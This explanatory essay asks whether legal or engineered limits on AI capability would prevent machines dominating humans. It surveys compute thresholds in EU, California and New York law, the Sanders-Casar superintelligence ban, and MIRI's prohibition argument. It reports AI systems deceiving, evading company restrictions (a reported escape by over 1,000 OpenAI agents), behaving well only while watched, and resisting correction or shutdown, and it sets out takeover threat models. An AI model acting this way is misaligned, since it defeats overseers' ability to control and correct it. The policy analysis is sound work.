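# Would legal or technical limits on machine intelligence prevent AI from dominating humans?

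## The claim that machines without limits will dominate humans

In July 2014 Louis Del Monte, a physicist and entrepreneur, warned that no legislation governed how intelligent machines may be or how interconnected they may become. He said in Business Insider India's *By 2045, Physicist Says 'The Top Species Will No Longer Be Humans'* (2014) that if this continued, the exponential trend would lead to the singularity, here meaning the point at which machine intelligence exceeds the combined intelligence of all people. He expected the singularity by 2045 at the latest, and said that from then on "the top species will no longer be humans, but machines."

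Twelve years later the companies that build the most capable AI systems raise the same question themselves. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that there should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. So it is worth taking Del Monte's few sentences apart. They run four steps together:

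1. No law limits how intelligent a machine may be.
2. The trend towards more capable machines therefore continues.
3. Machines surpass people.
4. Machines dominate people.

Del Monte's inference from "no law" to "the trend continues" is weaker than it looks. Money, research and competition drive the trend, and the lack of a law only means that nobody has to stop. Del Monte has to assume that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would interrupt the trend. Anyone who thinks a law would solve the problem also has to assume that developers would obey it.

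Even if machines surpass people, it takes a further argument to show that they would dominate them. Del Monte argued that machines would become self-conscious, learn to protect themselves, and perhaps see humans as people see harmful insects, because humans start wars and write computer viruses. His evidence was a 2009 experiment in Lausanne, Switzerland, in which robots designed to cooperate in finding resources learned to deceive one another and hoard the resources. Those robots were far less intelligent than humans, so the experiment shows at most that quite simple machines can learn to deceive. It is little evidence of what greater intelligence would add. Del Monte was also less certain in his book, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, than in the interview. The Kirkus Reviews review lists three scenarios from the book, and humans keep control in one of them.

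Turing made a similar claim long before Del Monte. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) expected machines to overtake human thinking soon after they began to think. He reasoned that machines would not die and could talk to each other to sharpen their wits, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control," a passage that the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024) quotes in *Close the Gates*. Both of Turing's reasons concern what machines are like. Del Monte added the role of law, and with it the suggestion that people could change the outcome. Turing moved from superior intellect to control about as quickly as Del Monte did.

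### What the terms mean

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that easily beats the world champion is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

*Dominance* is a state in which AI systems, and no longer people, determine what happens to humanity. It need not involve violence. Del Monte himself expected no war, and imagined people slowly turning into cyborgs and thinking they had never had it better. A more economic version appears in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, the text of a lecture that its author gave at Harvard in a personal capacity. Imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, and do all of it better than people can, even people with AI assistance. Human managers only slow such a company down, so its owners have a strong reason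 to take their hands off. If that happens across the economy, people lose their primacy over commerce without anyone having attacked them. (A world in which a handful of people rule everyone else by means of AI would be grim too, but it is not dominance in the sense used here, since people would still be deciding.)

Three kinds of limits might prevent AI from dominating humans. A *legal limit* is a law or treaty that forbids building or running AI above a stated level. It fails if one capable developer ignores it. An *engineered restriction* is a limit that people build into an AI system or its chips. Del Monte's own remedy, as reported by Emerj, an AI research and media company, was to hard-wire such limits into the machines. An engineered restriction fails if the system or its owner finds a way around it. A *natural limit* is set by physics, energy, chip supply, data or cost, not by human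 choice. Nobody can break it, but it may lie far above the level at which machines become dangerous.

### How developers make a model

Modern AI systems gain their abilities through training; nobody writes them in by hand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of the process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). In his account, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict a huge body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out the abilities the model learned during that training.

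The prediction stage is called *pretraining*. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the right token would have scored higher. Then it does the same again, trillions of times. Developers track the result on text that they have kept out of the training data:

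loss = average of −log(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower loss is better, and a model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

Text contains proofs, programs and arguments, so a model that can follow them is better at predicting the next word. OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity, or loss, on its own program code. Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, which makes it hard to choose a legal limit.

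The stage after pretraining is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training models to have these last three qualities is part of *alignment*, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

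Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability by itself. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. But on an index that combines many capability tests into one number, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149.

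### Why more computing power produced more capable models

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a typical language model, pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each training token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

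More compute makes it possible to train a model with more parameters, which can store finer patterns, and on more text, from which it learns them. For a given design, the effect on prediction is regular enough to forecast. It is much harder to say which practical skills will follow, though Aguirre notes that nearly all of them improve at least somewhat. The newsletter ChinaTalk points out in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took.

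According to Aguirre, the compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of 100 million in the ten years to 2024, doubling every four and a half months. Del Monte's book, according to Kirkus Reviews, described a trend of computing performance doubling every 18 months, or growing about a hundredfold in ten years. He was right that growth would continue, but he badly underestimated its speed because companies bought vastly more chips as well as faster ones.

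Better algorithms also make models more capable. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is under five times the estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Much of the improvement that the extra compute doesn't explain came from better algorithms. Researchers therefore also use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶.

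In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that progress up to 2030 could slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Evidence since then points towards acceleration, at least for now. Cotra and Denain fitted lines to OpenAI's published figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast, though the steeper part covers less than a year at a single company. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computers, and less to automation. But he thinks it is conceivable that AI will make many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. That would be a form of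 *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

### The question as a comparison of probabilities

Del Monte flatly predicted that machines without limits will dominate humans. For deciding about limits, it is more useful to compare how likely dominance is with and without a given limit.

Let S stand for "someone builds superintelligence" and D for "machines dominate", both within the same fixed period, say this century. Then

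P(D) = P(S) × P(D|S) + P(not S) × P(D|not S)

where P(D|S) is the probability of dominance if superintelligence exists, and P(D|not S) the probability if it does not. The second of these is small but hardly zero, since the company in *The Silent Consensus* could push its managers aside with systems that fall short of superintelligence.

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They are there to show the arithmetic and are nobody's forecast.

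| Case | P(S) | P(D\|S) | P(D\|not S) | P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.244 |
| A limit makes superintelligence much less likely | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.104 |
| The same limit, and developers use the time for safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.074 |
| A limit only delays superintelligence, and developers use the time well | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.084 |
| A weak limit, and careless developers get there first | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.286 |

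In the first row the sum is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.244. In the second it is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.104, so the limit cuts the risk by more than half. When a limit changes only P(S), it reduces the risk by the fall in P(S) multiplied by the difference between P(D|S) and P(D|not S). If ordinary AI were almost as likely as superintelligence to displace people, a ban on superintelligence alone would reduce the risk only slightly.

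A limit will usually change P(D|S), though. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Mowshowitz accepts that builders can make things much worse, and doubts that Anthropic's own standard is close to good enough. If builders' choices matter, extra time could help, provided that developers use it for safety work. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for similar work, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman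 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). These small examples show that developers can use time this way, but nobody knows how much a few weeks lower P(D|S).

A limit can also raise P(D|S) if it binds careful developers but not careless ones, because the careless ones may then build superintelligence first. This is more of a concern when the limit works poorly, since a smaller rise in P(D|S) would cancel its benefit. If the limit lowers P(S) to 0.3, P(D|S) would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.77 before people were worse off than with no limit. If it lowers P(S) only to 0.7, a rise from 0.3 to 0.34 is enough.

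The usual fear is that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that slowed down. ChinaTalk considers this fear overstated. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models as they are released, so an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese laboratories. Whether a slowdown would increase or reduce the danger also depends on whether the Chinese laboratories are less careful than the American ones, which the estimate does not cover.

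The three main positions on what to do differ largely in which of these probabilities they aim to change. Aguirre and others who want to prohibit superintelligence aim to lower P(S). Aguirre would do this with an indefinite compute cap, which is a legal limit on training compute, not just a threshold above which developers must report a training run. Altman and Brockman want limits that rise as safeguards improve. This is a kind of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, and it aims mainly to lower P(D|S). Opponents of legal limits expect them to fail, to favour the less careful, or to sacrifice benefits that outweigh the reduction in risk. Much of the disagreement concerns six questions: whether anyone can measure machine intelligence well enough to limit it, how long a compute cap holds while algorithms improve, whether states can enforce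 a limit in every country, whether natural limits will stop progress without a law, whether engineered restrictions would hold against a system cleverer than its designers, and whether greater intelligence brings power over people.

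## What the law now says about how capable an AI system may be

The first step of Del Monte's claim, that no law limits how intelligent a machine may be, was true in 2014. Since then, the EU, California and New York have passed laws that set thresholds for training compute. Crossing these thresholds triggers extra legal duties for developers, but the thresholds don't cap how capable a system may be.

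A *threshold* triggers duties, such as testing the model for dangers or reporting to a regulator, for any developer whose training run passes it. A developer who meets those duties may train a model of any size. A *cap* forbids training runs above a set limit. Road law uses both kinds of rule. A lorry above a certain weight needs a driver with a special licence, and it may not cross a weak bridge whoever is driving. A licensing rule for AI lies between the two. It forbids a model until a regulator approves it, so how much it limits AI depends on what the regulator is willing to approve.

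Legislators use compute for both purposes because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens passes 10²⁵ FLOP at about 170 billion parameters and 10²⁶ FLOP at about 1.7 trillion.

### Thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the lowest threshold of the three. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), assess and reduce any large-scale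 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties don't prevent anyone from training a larger model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so its standard rises as the technology improves.

The Commission has one power that resembles a limit. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But the power applies to one model at a time and concerns the European market. A company that trained a superintelligence in Nevada and used it only in its own offices there would not have put anything on that market. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but these bans apply regardless of how capable the system is.

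California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers systems the public never sees. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and so causing mass casualties or very large losses. The law therefore already requires developers to explain how they deal with something close to the beginning of AI dominance.

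New York came closer to a real limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. California's legislature had passed a comparable prohibition in 2024, in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

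| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue condition | None | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | Applies above $500 million a year |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
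| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The two state thresholds may exclude many of the models legislators meant to cover. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below them, so the duties for individual frontier models would not apply. Aguirre estimates that even GPT-4 would exceed the European threshold.

Congress could also pass a law that overrides the state laws. Proposals to do so often exempt "generally applicable" state laws. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it places new requirements specifically on AI companies.

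### The federal position in the United States

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Trump's Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, though it includes some measures on national security risks.

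The administration has a voluntary arrangement instead of a licensing requirement. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before public release. Officials may learn a lot from this, but developers can decline to take part, and those that do take part do not need permission to release their models.

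Trump has said openly that he does not want a limit. At the United Nations in September 2026, he promised that "we will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have been using the word in its technical sense. He was announcing that government documents should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake, and Common Dreams thought he did not know that the term had a meaning of its own. His opposition to limits on AI in general was clearer. In the same speech, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race with China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

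Some Republicans in Congress would go further than the president's voluntary process. Representative Jay Obernolte has circulated a draft law, summarised in his office's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, with a title on frontier AI governance. It defines terms that SB 53 also uses, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", and adds independent organisations that would verify what developers do. Much like California's law, the draft is framed in terms of duties and inspections.

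### What China's rules limit

China controls the release of AI systems more tightly than the United States does, but for different reasons. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also forbid certain political and social content and require providers to use lawful training data and deal with illegal output. Separate rules from 2025 require labels on AI-generated material.

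In practice, this lets the authorities keep a chatbot off the market, a power no American federal agency has. But they use it to judge what a system might tell the public, and a very capable model can pass such an assessment as easily as a weak one. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model of any size for its own research. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses the danger that people lose control of advanced AI, but it is guidance and sets no maximum for compute or capability.

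### The bill that would ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the proposal that would most directly make Del Monte's premise false. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain warning signs, and temporarily pause large training runs. These three measures would affect developers at very different times.

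The permanent ban covers two sorts of system, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports from the bill. A system counts as artificial superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had tightened the first half since announcing the bill. Their earlier summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, spoke of systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, which would have caught a system that was merely as good as people at many things. Even the later wording sets the bar lower than the usual idea of superintelligence, since a system need only exceed human performance, and not by far. (Whether a regulator could tell when a system had done so is a problem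 of measurement.)

The second half of the definition matters for the question of dominance because it covers systems able to disempower people, whatever their general intelligence. Banning such systems also lowers the chance that less clever machines come to dominate, while a ban only on systems cleverer than people lowers just the chance that someone builds superintelligence. It would do little about a gradual transfer of decisions, however, because no single system would need the ability to overthrow anybody.

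The ban on systems that show warning signs of superintelligence would probably affect developers first. The bill calls these signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and lists six. According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. No person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including deployment inside the developer's own company, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out.

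Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which warned that current models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but Reason seems right that the sponsors cannot easily describe today's models this way and also present the bill as a ban on something that does not exist yet. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary describes a system's ability to change its own functions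 only as a warning sign to watch for, but Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with such traits.

The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. It would cover "advanced AI systems", generally those that took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations to train, and the head of the new department would adjust that figure every year. According to The Standard, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one they had not already released. The threshold would therefore be a true cap on training compute while the pause lasted. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a developer from fine-tuning a released model to correct a safety fault, unless the bill's provisions on removing dangerous capabilities allowed it.

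The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. This would give the government a lot of influence over a law meant to constrain development. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and issuing lax rules.

After the pause, the cap would become a licensing system. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment. The department, with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor models throughout their life cycle. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. If someone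 built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

Company decision-makers and independent individuals who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose the assets and intellectual property involved in a violation, or face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. In criminal law, recklessness normally means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead regardless, so a prosecutor would not have to show that an executive set out to build a superintelligence.

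### A narrower bill about evaluation

A year earlier, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a much less drastic bill, *S. 2938* (2025). It would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers could not deploy such a model without complying with the programme, and those who broke this rule would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

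This bill forbids developers from avoiding the evaluation. A developer who cooperated could still train a model with 10²⁷ or 10²⁸ operations, so the bill's compute figure is a threshold for evaluation rather than a cap. The government would be looking for superintelligence. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to get round human control. Hawley and Blumenthal would have officials find out how close developers were to building such systems and leave Congress to decide what to do about it. Sanders and Casar have already decided on a limit, which they would set at a tenth of this bill's compute threshold.

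### Prospects after the midterms

Both versions of the Sanders-Casar bill are still in committee. When the sponsors introduced them, Republicans controlled Congress and the bill faced long odds, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day.

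That improves the odds of a hearing or even a vote more than the odds of a law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers. The bill has also failed to win over some natural allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

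Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions, but the people behind them were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so it isn't clear that voters were asking for a ban.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. It would target the process most likely to make AI surpass people quickly, and would leave the new department and the general pause for later. It would need better drafting than the present bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

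### Where Del Monte's premise still holds

Del Monte's premise still holds in the United States and China, where developers train the most capable models. Neither country has a law in force that forbids models above a given level of compute or intelligence. The premise also holds in the European Union, although the Commission can take a particular model off the market there. South Korea, whose AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, has also set a threshold for safety duties. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill to ban superintelligent AI, but Parliament has not passed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a cap that would apply to many countries, but it does not yet bind any government.

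There is now legislation on the subject, whereas in 2014 Del Monte said there was none. A large developer in California has to tell the state how it would handle a model that escaped its control, but it may still build the model.

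## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to forbid superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has spent two decades studying how to control machines smarter than people. In their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, whether a careful company or a reckless one built it first.

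MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning at length. In outline it runs:

1. The leading developers are trying to build AI that surpasses people, and progress will not stop by itself at the human level.
2. Current methods do not let anyone choose what goals such a system will have.
3. Nobody could correct a superintelligence that turned out to have the wrong goals.
4. So nobody should build one until scientists agree that they can do it without destroying humanity.

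(The conclusion also requires that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried, which depends on whether superior intelligence brings power.)

AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence. MIRI's main evidence that AI won't stop at the human level is that it has quickly passed that level in other areas. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, went from beginner to better than any human in three days. Go is an easy case because a program can play itself endlessly and the winner is always clear, whereas most scientific research gives no such clear result. Still, OpenAI's models have begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, so AI seems unlikely to stop at the human level.

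### Why MIRI expects the wrong goals

Training shapes a model's behaviour. A model whose goal is to help people will give the same answers as one whose only goal is high grades, as long as the graders can tell good answers from bad ones. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns which behaviour gets it whipped without coming to care whether you live.

MIRI also compares AI training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it left people with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nourishing food until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar stand-ins for what developers want, which will match it during training but diverge from it once the system is clever enough to find new options. Researchers call the problem of getting a particular goal into a system *inner alignment*,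 and the problem of picking a goal that would be safe to put there *outer alignment*. MIRI considers both unsolved, but thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they need not yet worry about picking the wrong goal.

A system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak, whatever its goals, so testing it then would not show how it would behave once it had power. MIRI makes the comparison that you would not find out whether a candidate for high office abuses power by giving them some in a board game while they know you are watching.

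Recent incidents suggest that developers cannot fully determine how their systems behave. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

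Failing to choose a system's goals exactly would not necessarily lead to extinction, because developers may still get something close. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be fatal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with the land, energy and materials that people need to live. But training repeatedly pushes systems towards helpful behaviour rather than drawing goals at random, and MIRI grants that it is much less random than natural selection. The dispute is over whether a goal that is slightly wrong stays slightly wrong when a far more capable system pursues it. MIRI thinks the error would grow until it killed us, and nobody has a system on which to test this. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the thesis of MIRI's book unproven for similar reasons, and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds that the book gives little argument for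 two important premises it relies on.

### Why correction might come too late

Developers now correct a faulty model by retraining it. MIRI claims that a sufficiently capable system would stop them, even without a survival instinct. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its queen, but it defends the piece because losing it would make winning less likely. Similarly, for almost any goal, a system is less likely to achieve it if people switch the system off or give it a different goal. A system that plans well enough will therefore treat both as obstacles.

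Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) opens with the loss of Viking 1, a Mars lander that had no goals of its own. The lander had been working on the surface for six years when its battery began to fail. Engineers could still send it commands, but no one could reach it to make repairs. In November 1982 they sent a command to improve the battery's charging. It overwrote the data that kept the antenna pointed at Earth, and they never heard from the lander again. Engineers trying to repair a superintelligence would face similar difficulties, and the machine would also be working against them.

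How much of this applies to AI depends on what happens before the point of no return. If weaker systems make clumsy attempts to escape control, developers get warnings and can learn from them. MIRI expects such attempts, but fears that their clumsiness will convince people there is nothing to worry about. OpenAI had such a warning when it discovered its runaway agents. How a company responds to a warning depends a good deal on what its competitors are doing.

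### Why the missing rule is itself a cause

Del Monte thought the lack of a law lets the trend continue. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that developers continue partly because no law binds the others. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he imagines Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, deciding that the work is too dangerous and trying to close the laboratory. Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed it, the researchers would move to other companies, and those companies would buy the chips. Yudkowsky also argues that partial restraint would not bring partial safety, because shutting down 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later.

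AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* describes a general pattern in which people who each act sensibly in their own interest produce a result that none of them wants. For example, suppose developers A and B can each either build superintelligence or hold back.

- If both hold back, each gets 20 points from ordinary AI.
- If one builds, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both build, each has an even chance of the prize.
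- If anyone builds, there is a 5% risk of a catastrophe, which destroys the prize and costs each of them 1,000.

A lone builder's expected payoff is then 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, A holds back | 20, 20 | −50, 45 |
| No rule, A builds | 45, −50 | −2.5, −2.5 |
| Penalty of 60 for building, A holds back | 20, 20 | −50, −15 |
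| Penalty of 60 for building, A builds | −15, −50 | −62.5, −62.5 |

With no rule, A does better by building superintelligence, whatever B does. Building gives A 45 rather than 20 if B holds back, and an expected −2.5 rather than −50 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and expect −2.5, when they could have had 20 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If anyone who built were sure to face a penalty of 60, each developer would do better by holding back, whatever the other did. Both would then get 20, and neither would incur the penalty.

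The risk of catastrophe changes what the rule has to do. In this model, developers who put the risk below about 3% would both rather race than have the ban. Between 3% and 7%, they face the dilemma in the table. Above 7%, A builds only if it fears that B is building. At a 20% risk, for instance, A should hold back unless it thinks B is more than 78% likely to be building. Developers who think the risk is high mainly need the rule to assure them that nobody is cheating, while those who think it is 5% need the penalty.

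Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same distinction in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But they think a government that understood the danger would see a "race to suicide" and want the treaty for its own protection. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, extends the argument to sovereignty. He holds that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that would strip all states of control (Browne, 2026).

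Others find this too hopeful. An opponent quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a rival who secretly builds a well-behaved superintelligence wins permanently. The model above gives a threshold of 50% only if a catastrophe means a loss of only 60 points, which is less than the prize is worth, or if A is about 95% sure that B is cheating. The worry about secrecy is reasonable, but it supports inspections at least as much as racing.

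In practice, developers seem freer to pause than the table implies. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work for a time in 2026 without any law requiring it. But a pause of a few weeks does a developer little harm, and a halt of years would do much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide ban.

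### Aguirre's case for stopping short

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI, argues that people would lose control of a superintelligence even if somebody found out how to make it care about them. He agrees with MIRI that nobody knows how to do this.

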